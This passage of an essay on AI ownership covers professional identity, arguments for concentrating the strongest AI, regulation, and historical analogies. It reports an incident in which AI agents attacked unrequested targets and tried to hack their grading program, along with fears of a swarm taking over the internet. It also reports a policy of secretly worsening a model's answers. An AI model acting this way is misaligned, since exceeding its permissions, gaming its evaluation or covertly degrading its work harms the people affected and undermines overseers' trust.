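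The other reply is that competition pushes people out only where the rules allow it. A law requiring an accountant to check every return would add $200 to every practice's price, so no practice would lose clients to a domestic rival by obeying it. Citizens who still had votes and incomes could demand such laws, which is a good reason to distribute ownership before their labour loses its value. Kulveit and colleagues support mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. The accountants' law could work within one country, but limits on military AI would need agreement between rival governments.

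## Professional identity

A law requiring an accountant to check every AI-prepared tax return would keep her employed, but she might spend her days approving work she used to do herself. Whether she would still feel like an accountant is a question about her professional identity. *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) describes professional identity as a person's answers to "Who am I as a member of this profession?" and "What do I do?" Professional identity has four parts.

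- Mastery: she is good at something that takes years to learn.
- Discretion: she decides how to use that skill.
- Recognition: clients and colleagues treat her as someone who has the skill.
- Purpose: the work serves an end she thinks worthwhile, such as keeping a family business solvent.

Professional identity differs from job satisfaction, which is how much someone likes their job. The accountant in the earlier example might enjoy the short hours and her colleagues' company while feeling that she was no longer really an accountant. Professional identity also differs from status, her rank in other people's eyes, which would rise if she became office manager, even if she never prepared another return. It is also separate from income. With many AI suppliers, she earned $94,000, up from $76,000 before AI, and the calculation of her income would be the same whether she or the software decided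 which expenses to claim.

### From control to identity

In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Great Divide*, a collection of essays by experts, the network engineer Russ White predicts that AI will turn people from users of tools into tools of the systems, and that those who own and manage the systems will control society. This is a forecast rather than evidence, but there is an argument behind it:

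1. Professional identity rests partly on discretion.
2. Whoever controls an AI system can prescribe how people work with it.
3. Concentrated control of AI therefore weakens professional identity.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. In an office, the employer usually decides how staff must use the AI, while "concentrated control" refers to the whole industry. If 100,000 accountancy practices each ran their own model, they could all still forbid their accountants to depart from its answers. Conversely, a single supplier could let accountants overrule its model whenever they liked.

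The argument also needs the premise that having fewer owners makes such rules more likely or harder to escape. The second is plausible. An accountant who disliked her practice's rules could look for a practice with different ones, but moving would not help if every practice rented the same system and the supplier had provided no way to overrule it.

### Mrs. Fields Cookies

The cookie chain whose headquarters planned its managers' work is an early example of the second premise. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, its software determined which varieties each shop should promote and whether to call in extra staff. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the software, designed by the husband of co-founder Debbi Fields, also set hourly sales goals and compared them with sales on the same day a year earlier.

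The company had its own software system, so it didn't depend on a dominant supplier. It could overrule the managers because it owned the shops. The Los Angeles Times' *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe* reported 350 shops in 1986, all company-owned. An independent baker with the same program could have ignored its advice. Employees could therefore lose their discretion as these managers did, even if every firm owned its AI.

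The case is better evidence about discretion than about identity. Some managers may have been glad to stop forecasting cookie sales and taken more pride in looking after customers.

### The loan consultants

Strich and colleagues studied how such a change affected people's view of themselves. In 2019 they interviewed 39 loan consultants and 14 managers at a large banking group, and 11 people at the company that supplied its AI system. They called the system CleverLoan to keep the bank anonymous. Since 2017, CleverLoan had approved or rejected private loans of up to $100,000 and set their terms. Consultants typed in the customer's details and passed on the decision, which they could not change.

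The researchers illustrate the difference with a consultant called Sarah and Tim, a customer she has known for years, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house. He is sometimes overdrawn and still owes money to another bank. Before CleverLoan, Sarah would have approved the loan because she knew him. With CleverLoan, the rejection appears within minutes, and she has to explain it to him using a guideline the system generated.

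Experienced consultants had thought of themselves as "creative artists" who made customers' dreams come true. One said the job had felt something like being a mayor or a pastor. Most now felt that the system had reduced them to data entry assistants. But the bank had also made loan consultants of front-desk staff, who used to greet customers and fill in transfer forms, and they felt promoted. One liked that "you can't actually make mistakes" when the system makes the decision.

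Both groups had the same job description, used the same tool and worked for the same owner, so the reason they felt so differently was what each had before. Experienced consultants lost discretion over loans. The former front-desk staff had never had that discretion, and they gained recognition as consultants.

Some experienced consultants tried to regain their discretion. They learned that the system rejected people who had recently arrived in Germany, and one described changing a customer's length of stay from one year to two years to get an approval. The supplier could detect such changes and usually tolerated them from a single consultant, but it intervened when it found a cluster in one branch.

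The supplier had a lot of control. European law required that someone be able to understand and verify the decision rules, but the few people at the supplier who knew them didn't share them with the bank's managers or consultants. The supplier's board also approved new lending criteria. A bank with its own copy of the system could have explained the rules to its staff or let them appeal against a decision, but it may not have wanted to. The bank bought CleverLoan partly because it blamed high default rates on consultants' inconsistent judgements, and defaults fell afterwards. Sarah's discretion was good for her identity and for Tim, but perhaps not for the bank.

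Competition also pushed the bank towards automation. Online banks offered cheaper loans in days, while the bank's consultants took weeks, and many customers had left. More rivals with the same AI would have increased that pressure.

An earlier tool from the same supplier only made recommendations, which consultants could change or ignore. CleverLoan gave them less control, but it was also more capable, so the differences consultants described may not be due to control alone. The researchers also interviewed people only after the change, and experienced consultants may have remembered their old jobs too fondly. Still, automated lending doesn't have to exclude staff. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, found that several people at a bank usually take part in a lending decision and often intervene in it.

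People can also rebuild an identity around a technology they don't own. Strich and colleagues describe research by Nelson and Irwin on librarians, who at first disparaged internet searches. After working with search engines, the librarians came to see them as an opportunity and redefined their profession. Unlike the loan consultants, the librarians could choose how to use the tool.

### Mathematicians who choose AI, and those who feel they must

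By 2026, AI could do work that mathematicians had considered the core of their profession. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI "a fantastic tool" for a mathematician at Baker's career stage. Baker has used it, apparently by choice, to prove new theorems, write software and proofread exams.

Younger mathematicians have been much less happy. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three MIT doctoral students, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. They asked whether the chance of staying in academic mathematics had risen or fallen over the last couple of months. It had fallen for 69.9% and, as Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports, risen for only 9%. Romero also gives these results:

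| | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation to work on mathematical research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Difficulty of getting a tenured job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

People chose whether to take part in the survey, so those most worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that the sample doesn't represent all mathematicians. The question also measures a change in expectations, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 80% counts the same as someone about to leave.

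Few of these mathematicians had a boss who ordered them to use AI, but many were under pressure to use it. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese account of the survey, more than 60% of those who used AI for research paid for it themselves, and about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. Others faced pressure from senior colleagues. Some supervisors told doctoral students who brought them a problem to ask the AI, and some professors gave young researchers AI-generated proofs to check.

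A third group falls between people who choose an AI tool and people whose employer imposes one. They dislike the tool and can decide how to use it, but they need it to keep up with rivals who use it.

### Would wider ownership have changed their answers?

If every mathematics department had owned a copy of the best models in the summer of 2026, students would have saved their subscription fees. They might also have worried less about research funding, since nearly 70% of respondents feared that it was moving to private AI laboratories.

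Mathematicians might also have used the models differently. In September, days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, complained of a "severe misalignment" between AI companies' goals and those of their discipline. Howlett (2026) explains in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the companies were racing to solve famous problems to show off their models, while the medallists wanted mathematics to advance human understanding. Their complaint is about control, since a department with its own model could have used it to explain old proofs, or kept it away from problems its students were working on.

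But the departments would have had to trust one another. One respondent's research group showed a visitor a problem it had been working on for months, and everyone agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the head of the group a complete AI-generated proof. The visitor needed only access to a model, and wider ownership would let more people do the same. A single owner that answered to mathematicians could enforce such an agreement more easily than thousands of separate owners.

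Wider ownership also wouldn't help the job market much. One respondent compared the $40,000 a year a university might spend on a postdoc with $2,000 for a professor's use of AI. On those figures, an AI supplier would have to charge more than twenty times as much before the postdoc became cheaper. If competition cut the price of AI to $200, the university's saving would grow only from $38,000 to $39,800.

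Most of the 70% would therefore probably have given the same answer. Their rivals could still have produced proofs in an afternoon, and 76.5% of those who answered said they would be unhappy if an AI solved a problem they had worked on. The survey can't confirm this, because all the respondents lived in a world where the same few companies owned the leading models. A cheap partial test may soon be possible. In November, OpenAI expanded a free-access programme that aims to reach up to 200,000 researchers. The programme removes the cost of a subscription without changing who owns the models. If mathematicians who joined it were as discouraged as those who hadn't, price would not be the main problem.

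### The four parts

Mastery depends mostly on how capable AI is. A skill loses some of its distinction when a machine can match it, whoever owns the machine, and people lose skills they stop practising. Control matters mainly because it determines whether they may keep practising. To stay in practice, a self-employed accountant can prepare some returns by hand, but Sarah can't decide every tenth loan herself.

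Discretion is the part of professional identity that most clearly depends on control, though usually control within the workplace. Employers decided how much freedom the cookie managers and loan consultants had. The AI supplier matters when it hides the rules or offers no way to overrule the system, and more so when there are no other suppliers. Capability also matters, because employers have a reason to stop workers from overruling a system that makes fewer mistakes than people.

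Recognition often depends on a skill being scarce. At the bank, only trained consultants could grant loans before CleverLoan. Afterwards, a short course was enough, and experienced consultants felt people respected them less. Spreading AI more widely would make such skills even less scarce. Newcomers may benefit, as the front-desk staff did. An anonymous mathematician in Proofs and Prompts' *Could AI Help Mathematics Escape the Meritocracy Trap?* (2026) hopes AI will help challenge a system that gives people very unequal opportunities to do mathematics.

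A profession can also change what it recognises without owning any AI. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematicians to move away from an "ownership culture", meaning credit for being first to prove a result. They propose that departments base hiring more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, and less on papers alone. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that mathematicians have always decided which theorems matter, and that a machine cannot decide what matters to people. If proofs become easy to produce, mathematicians may reasonably value them less and value something else more. This is a good answer to the charge that they are just changing their standards because machines can meet the old ones, but it doesn't show that universities will pay for what mathematicians choose to value instead.

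The effect on the purpose of the work is harder to attribute. The loan consultants wanted to help families, and customers still got loans after the system took over. But CleverLoan also suggested further products, and experienced consultants turned to selling savings plans and other services because the AI had less influence there. A different owner might have designed the system to find each customer the cheapest loan, so control can change the purpose of the work.

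For the mathematicians, purpose was tied to doing the work themselves. Their most common reasons for choosing mathematics were to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, and solving problems came third. More than half said they would leave if research became only digesting and explaining AI's proofs, even though they could still work on understanding the results. One compared such a proof to a sturdy bridge between two mountain tops. You can cross it safely, but you won't know why it has to be there if you have never touched the rocks in the valley. If understanding comes from the struggle to find a proof, AI can weaken mathematicians' sense of purpose no matter who owns the AI.

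### A study that would test the claim

None of these studies varies who owns an AI system while keeping the system the same. The loan study has one owner and two groups of workers, and the mathematicians' survey has no comparison group. A better study would randomly assign 100 accountancy practices to five groups of 20 and give them all the same open-weight model, with no updates for a year.

| Who holds the model | Who sets its rules | Can accountants overrule it? |
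|---|---|---|
| An outside supplier | The supplier | No |
| An outside supplier | The supplier | Yes |
| The practice | The partners | No |
| The practice | The partners | Yes |
| Each accountant | The accountant | Yes |

The researchers would ask about mastery, discretion, recognition and purpose separately, before the model was introduced and again a year later. They would hold pay constant so that a rise in income didn't hide a loss of identity. They would also assign whole practices rather than individuals, because people judge their position partly by comparing themselves with colleagues, as the loan consultants did.

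If accountants felt much the same whether the supplier or the practice held the model, but felt better when they could overrule it, their rights at work would matter more than who owned the AI. If accountants with their own copies did better than employees who could overrule the practice's model, it would also matter whether accountants owned the AI themselves. Experiments in real firms are feasible. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran one with a large European savings bank to find out whether customers benefit when a human adviser works alongside AI.

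We would learn less about recognition from such an experiment, because recognition depends on what the rest of the profession can do. The experiment would also be a poor model of the mathematicians' problem, since giving some of them their own AI wouldn't stop someone else's AI from proving their theorems first.

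## The case for keeping the strongest AI in few hands

An accountancy practice might run its own copy of an open-weight model to prepare tax returns. The same model may also be able to find flaws in other companies' software or explain dangerous laboratory work, and whoever holds the copy decides what to ask of it. The danger a model poses could therefore depend on how many people could misuse it and who could stop them, as well as on what it can do.

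People who would restrict the strongest AI argue roughly as follows.

Premise 1: Some AI capabilities will let one user harm a very large number of people.

Premise 2: As more people and organisations hold such AI, misuse and reckless competition become more likely.

Premise 3: Defence may lag behind attack, so society can't count on limiting the damage.

People who make this case conclude that only a few organisations should hold the strongest systems. The argument doesn't apply to models that can do little harm, so someone could accept it and still want most AI to be in many hands.

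### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes this argument about technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is why only nine states have them. If household materials were enough, he expects that hundreds of people would each destroy a city, out of hatred, for money or just to see what happened.

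Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly hurt them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

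Keeping a technology in few hands helps against only some of the dangers he describes. Even two nuclear powers might go to war out of fear alone if each could safely destroy the other by striking first. His general remedies are much stronger policing and global governance. For biology, he also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that people wouldn't own the machines themselves. The market for closed AI models is already similar, with a few suppliers and many customers.

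### Ability and motive

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that AI might make biological attacks more likely. Someone with the skill to start an epidemic has usually spent years in training and has a career to lose. Most people who want to kill at random lack that skill, and AI could supply it. He thinks the best objection is that such people still might not try, because an attack could infect the attacker and would take months of patient work. Amodei thinks attacks probably wouldn't start as soon as they became widely possible, but he doesn't want to rely on attackers being too impatient to carry them out.

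Suppose that each person who holds a dangerous model has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of everyone else. With N holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N.

| | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 5 holders | 0.0005% |
| 1 million holders | 63% |
| 1 million customers, whose suppliers' filters stop 99% of attempts | 1% |
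| The same, but one supplier has no filter and attackers switch to it | 63% |
| 1 million holders, with public defences that stop 99% of attempts | 1% |

The table supports the second premise, but it also shows that limiting the number of holders is only one way to reduce the danger. A million people can use the AI fairly safely if every supplier filters requests or defences are good enough.

Competition could make the filters hard to maintain. Amodei says that Anthropic's filter against biological weapons accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and he worries that companies could drop such filters to save money. For the accountancy practice, 5% of the $0.2m running cost is $10,000 a year, a useful saving for a supplier trying to undercut its rivals. A law could require every supplier to keep its filter, however many there were. The law would be much harder to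 enforce on private machines, where users can remove a model's safeguards. The second premise is therefore a stronger argument against releasing the weights of dangerous models than against having many suppliers.

The calculation also assumes that the five holders are no more dangerous than anyone else. An organisation with the strongest AI and the data centres to run millions of copies might be much more dangerous, because it could cause an accident or try to seize power. If each of the five had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the total risk would be about 5%, five times the risk from a million customers with working filters. The argument for few hands therefore depends on a fourth premise, that the holders will be safe enough.

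### Reckless competition

Rivals may take risks that none of them would take without competition. Bostrom imagines that Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear test would set fire to the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled teams that can build AI faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that more teams and more hostility between them can both increase the danger.

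This part of the second premise is a better argument for a single developer than for a few. Going from ten developers to three still leaves three companies racing, and they may race harder if each thinks it can win.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic. These incidents are good evidence that advanced AI can be dangerous, but they count against the fourth premise because they happened at the companies that would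 have the strongest systems if only a few companies had them.

Competition may sometimes improve safety too. Amodei says he asks new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He clearly benefits from telling this story, but it gives a plausible reason why a monopoly might be less careful than a company that has to compete for staff.

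### Can defence keep up?

Attackers already use AI to break into computer systems. Amodei wrote in January that AI-led cyberattacks had happened on a large scale, including for state-sponsored espionage, and that he expected them to become the main kind. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) reported in December that a spate of hacks that used, or seemed to use, AI had made warnings about cybersecurity more urgent.

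These attacks show that people do misuse AI, but not that wider access made these attacks possible, since a state's spies could probably get powerful AI whether control of it is concentrated or distributed. They also don't show that defence lags behind attack, because that depends on how many of the attacks ordinary security measures could have stopped. They are weak evidence about catastrophes too, because hacking is only an early step towards one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step towards a disaster doesn't establish the steps after it.

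Biological attacks may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks. Amodei argues that a disease spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment across whole populations. He has more hope for cyber defence, if people invest enough in it. Some biological defences are simple, but nobody has required them. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Checks on such orders would help whether few or many people controlled the strongest AI.

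### Slowing down the leaders

In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he wanted companies to slow down, partly because AI had begun to speed up AI research. In November he proposed legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. As VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he also suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and giving the government power to block training or releases. He still opposes a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

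On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety improved. Altman and Brockman also say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

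Neither proposal limits the number of developers. Amodei would control how fast AI improves, and Altman and Brockman would control how capable it becomes, so a world with twenty developers could adopt both. But a government can watch three companies more easily than twenty, and three can also reach agreement more easily. Amodei acknowledges that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support.

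He also accepts that concentrated power is dangerous. In his January essay he ranks AI companies as a threat after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that lead in AI and undemocratic countries with large data centres, which he finds "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of an AI company. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there could be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could command a drone army without needing anyone else to obey. He argues that only comparably powerful AI can defend people against powerful AI in hostile hands. If so, a single holder would be extremely dangerous, because nobody could resist it.

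### Replies to the argument

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, but in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026) he denies that a few companies should be the ones to manage the danger. He cites an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make," he writes. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism.

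Konwinski argues that safety comes from correcting errors, and that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could openly find mistakes. This answers the fourth premise well, since a company may miss faults in its own systems or prefer not to publish them. It answers the first less well, because people can learn from a plane crash but might not get the chance to learn from an engineered epidemic. Aviation also combines open investigation with strict licensing of aircraft.

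His remedy is a research commons, in which universities, companies and public bodies would share enough computing power to work on leading models. He accepts that it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. Because the commons wouldn't have to release every model to the public, it could reduce concentration without making dangerous ones widely available.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, challenges the third premise. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that people should speed up technologies that favour defence, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software. If defence works without anyone having to decide who is trustworthy, society needs fewer gatekeepers. Amodei supports many of these defences but doubts that they will be ready in time.

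Buterin's reply works best for software, where one fix can protect millions of users. If that approach fails and the world needs to slow down, he would rather restrict everyone than exempt a few. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he discusses chips that need regular authorisation from international bodies to keep running. These bodies could only authorise all the chips or none, so they couldn't let a favoured company keep working while others waited.

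### Who gains from the rules?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry instead of the public. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, than on government approval. Liability gives a company reason to be careful about harms it could afford to pay for, but it does much less to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

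Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big business created the rules in the first place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and asks why the industry should police itself. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei says the industry shouldn't police itself.

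The charge is plausible for rules with high fixed costs. If tests and audits cost $100 million a year, they would equal 0.2% of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion a year, but twice the revenue of a start-up that brings in $50 million. Exempting small companies would solve this, but a small company can also release a dangerous open-weight model.

It is less plausible that the waiting period would benefit the leaders. By Raschka's measure, open-weight models were 93 days behind in early December. A 90-day rule could nearly close that gap if it delayed the leaders for the full 90 days while everyone else kept improving. The leaders would benefit only if the law also stopped others from catching up or releasing their weights.

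One complaint about the government's existing review of new models is better supported. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials showed the unpublished framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A small developer can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, which would answer most of the complaint without ending the reviews.

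### Arrangements in between

| Arrangement | Premise it answers | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers, many users | More holders mean more misuse | Races between developers, customers' dependence |
| Delayed release | Defence lags behind attack | Threats that take longer than the delay to counter |
| Outside oversight of developers | The few will be safe enough themselves | Who oversees the overseers |
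| Limits on capability | One user can harm many people | Developers who haven't agreed to them |

When a few developers supply AI to many users, they can filter requests and close criminals' accounts while ordinary customers still benefit. But the developers also make the final decision on everyone else's access, as the access restrictions of 2026 showed. Letting users appeal account closures to an independent body would reduce that power without requiring developers to release model weights.

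Delayed release gives defenders a head start. If a new model finds flaws that software companies can repair in 20 days, giving those companies the model 30 days before everyone else could prevent most of the harm. The same 30 days would do little against a disease for which a vaccine takes a year. Restricting closed models may only delay wider access, because open-weight models have been reaching similar abilities within months. To keep a capability in few hands for longer, governments would have to stop developers everywhere, including in China, from releasing the weights of models that had it.

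Outside oversight is meant to guard against misconduct by the few who control the strongest AI. Amodei wants evaluators to have access like that of employees, so they can check how companies train their models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Because a company can dismiss evaluators it has invited, a legal right of access would make them more independent. Someone would also need to act on their findings. A government with the power to block training could stop a reckless company, but it could also hold back a model for political reasons or demand it for its own use. Published criteria and a right of appeal to the courts would make such abuses harder.

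## Is ownership the main determinant?

The third premise of the ownership claim is that ownership and control matter more than all other factors, including the law, the AI's abilities and how fast it improves. A legal right of access for evaluators, courts that could overturn a government's decision to block a model, a capped fee or a union contract would each change how AI affects people without changing who owns it. Whether the premise is true depends partly on what it means for one factor to matter more than another.

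### Three meanings of "main determinant"

- Largest effect: the factor whose realistic variation changes the outcome most.
- Necessary condition: a factor without which the outcome would not occur.
- Best lever: the factor that people can most readily change.

With an even split of the gain, the accountancy practice keeps $4.9m a year if there is one AI supplier and $5.8m if there are many, compared with $4.0m without AI. The AI's ability is necessary for any gain, but the number of suppliers affects how much of it the practice keeps.

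Which factor has the largest effect depends on the realistic alternatives. If the alternative is no AI at all, ability matters at least as much as ownership, since it adds $0.9m to what the practice keeps with one supplier and $1.8m with many. But the practice is more likely to be choosing between this year's model and last year's. If last year's model would let it produce $5.8m instead of $6.0m, the better model would add only $0.1m or $0.2m to what the practice keeps, while going from one supplier to many would add $0.8m or $0.9m. The most effective change could be something else, such as a law capping the fee at $0.3m, which would leave the practice with $5.7m under a single supplier.

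People who say that ownership determines the effects of AI rarely say what they mean by "determines". Most of the harms they describe can occur without concentrated ownership. For example, an accountant can lose her job to an AI that her employer owns, even if the AI industry has a thousand developers.

### When the effect of ownership depends on the technology

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. In the ten-person economy with a total income of 100, a person's income is

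income = 10 × [1 − k(1 − s)],

where k is the capital share and s runs from 0, if she owns no capital, to 1, if she owns a tenth of it. Suppose she starts with a tenth of the capital when the capital share is 35%, and ends with none when it is 90%. Her income falls from 10 to 1. If she loses her capital before the machines take over, the loss of capital costs her 3.5 and automation costs her another 5.5. If automation comes first, it costs her nothing, and losing her capital then costs her all 9. Ownership accounts for 39% of the same loss in one order and 100% in the other, so there is no correct way to divide the loss between the two.

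The effect of ownership also depends on how much labour AI replaces. As it replaces more, the number of AI suppliers may matter less to workers, while their own access to AI may matter more. Having many suppliers instead of one raised the accountant's wage by $9,000 while the practice needed her, but did not raise it once AI could do much of her job. AI that let her work alone raised her income by $24,000 in the first situation and by $36,000, from $64,000 to $100,000, in the second.

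Marciniak argues that the distribution of AI's gains depends on whether AI replaces or assists workers, who owns the system and its data, how much firms compete, and how much bargaining power workers have. If these factors interact, any ranking of them holds only under certain conditions, and anyone who claims that ownership matters most needs to say what those conditions are.

### Coffee on small farms and large estates

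In a few historical cases, people used much the same technology under different owners. In *Are Factor Endowments Fate?*, Nugent and Robinson (2010) compared four Latin American countries that came to depend on coffee exports in the 19th century. The countries had the same language and colonial ruler, and similar climates and growing methods. Smallholders grew much of the coffee in Costa Rica and Colombia, while large estates dominated in Guatemala and El Salvador.

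| | Costa Rica | Colombia | Guatemala | El Salvador |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee grown on farms under 10 hectares | 42% | 61% | 13% | 14% |
| Coffee grown on farms over 50 hectares | 38% | 14% | 80% | 58% |
| Adult literacy, 1900 | 36% | 34% | 12% | 26% |
| Adult literacy, 1930 | 67% | 52% | 19% | 27% |
| Income per person, 1995 | $5,850 | $6,130 | $3,340 | $2,610 |
| Continuously democratic since | 1948 | 1958 | 1996 | 1992 |

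The farm sizes come from different years between 1932 and 1966, so they give only a rough comparison. The literacy figures are more informative because they track each country over time. Over 30 years, literacy rose by one percentage point in El Salvador and by 31 points in Costa Rica.

Nugent and Robinson explain the difference in schooling with a version of the hold-up problem. Estate owners who could use force could push wages down after the work was done, so workers had little reason to make an effort. The owners, in turn, had little reason to pay for schools, since education is worth much less if people don't use it. In Costa Rica and Colombia, the elite made its money by lending to farmers and by buying and exporting their coffee. More productive farmers brought it more profit, so schools were a better investment.

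The smallholders did not control the whole trade. In Antioquia, Colombia, one cartel bought about 65% of the coffee. A farmer there was in a similar position to a firm that owns a copy of an open-weight model but must rent machines from one of a few cloud companies. Even this limited ownership was still associated with much better schooling.

It is harder to show that ownership caused the difference. Nugent and Robinson argue that politics came first. Costa Rica and Colombia had small armies, and their elites competed for power largely through elections. They passed laws that let small farmers gain title to land. Guatemala and El Salvador had more militarised governments and more landowners in power, and their elites seized land for themselves when coffee became profitable. Peaceful politics could have produced both the small farms and the later democracy, in which case the farms might have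 contributed little. Nugent and Robinson do accept that ownership helped to sustain the politics that had created it.

They also use other countries to test rival explanations. Nicaragua was almost as thinly populated as Costa Rica in the 1870s, with 6.8 people per square mile against 6.1, yet thirty families there obtained half of the land that the government privatised. This counts against the explanation that Costa Rica had too few people to staff large estates. In Venezuela, small farmers grew coffee through the 19th century. After 1899, a dictatorship strengthened the army, and local elites in at least one coffee district took the farmers' land.

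Comparing regions within Colombia removes some of the differences between national governments. In 1918, literacy was 45.7% in Caldas and 39.2% in Antioquia, both regions of small coffee farms, against a national average of 32.5%. But Antioquia already had far more children in school than average in 1874, when its great coffee expansion was beginning, so small coffee farms can't explain its whole lead in literacy.

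The coffee countries are good evidence for the first premise, since they grew the same crop with the same methods under very different patterns of ownership. They give weaker support to the second, that ownership changes people's lives. They count against the third, because political power largely determined who owned the land.

### Opening Bell's patents, then breaking up Bell

The Bell System offers a more closely controlled comparison. It ran most of the American telephone network, made its own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric, and owned Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor. The US government sued in 1949 to break it up. Under the 1956 settlement, Bell stayed whole but had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone and stay out of other industries.

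*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's, as a sign that inventors were building on them. It compared 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others from the same years and technical fields that had received as many citations before the lawsuit. Until 1954, other companies cited the two groups about equally often. From 1955 to 1960, they cited Bell's patents 17% more than the comparison predicted. The increase was 32% among small, young companies and individual inventors, and about 6% among the rest.

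A surge of interest in Bell's fields could have produced the same result. But four large companies that already had agreements to use Bell's patents, including General Electric, didn't cite them any more after the settlement than before. This makes a general surge less likely, but the evidence isn't conclusive because large companies in general responded little to the settlement.

Under the settlement, Bell kept its patents but could no longer refuse to license them. Bell had previously charged between 1% and 6% of the sale price, so the fee was often modest. Small companies may have gained more from no longer having to negotiate with Bell, which preferred to deal with companies that had patents to offer in return. Bell's case is therefore evidence about control more than ownership, and the law changed who had that control.

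The patents didn't help inventors in the telephone industry. Bell's local telephone companies still bought equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that other companies made, so a rival could copy Bell's technology but had almost nobody to sell it to. The published version of the study, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), likewise found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

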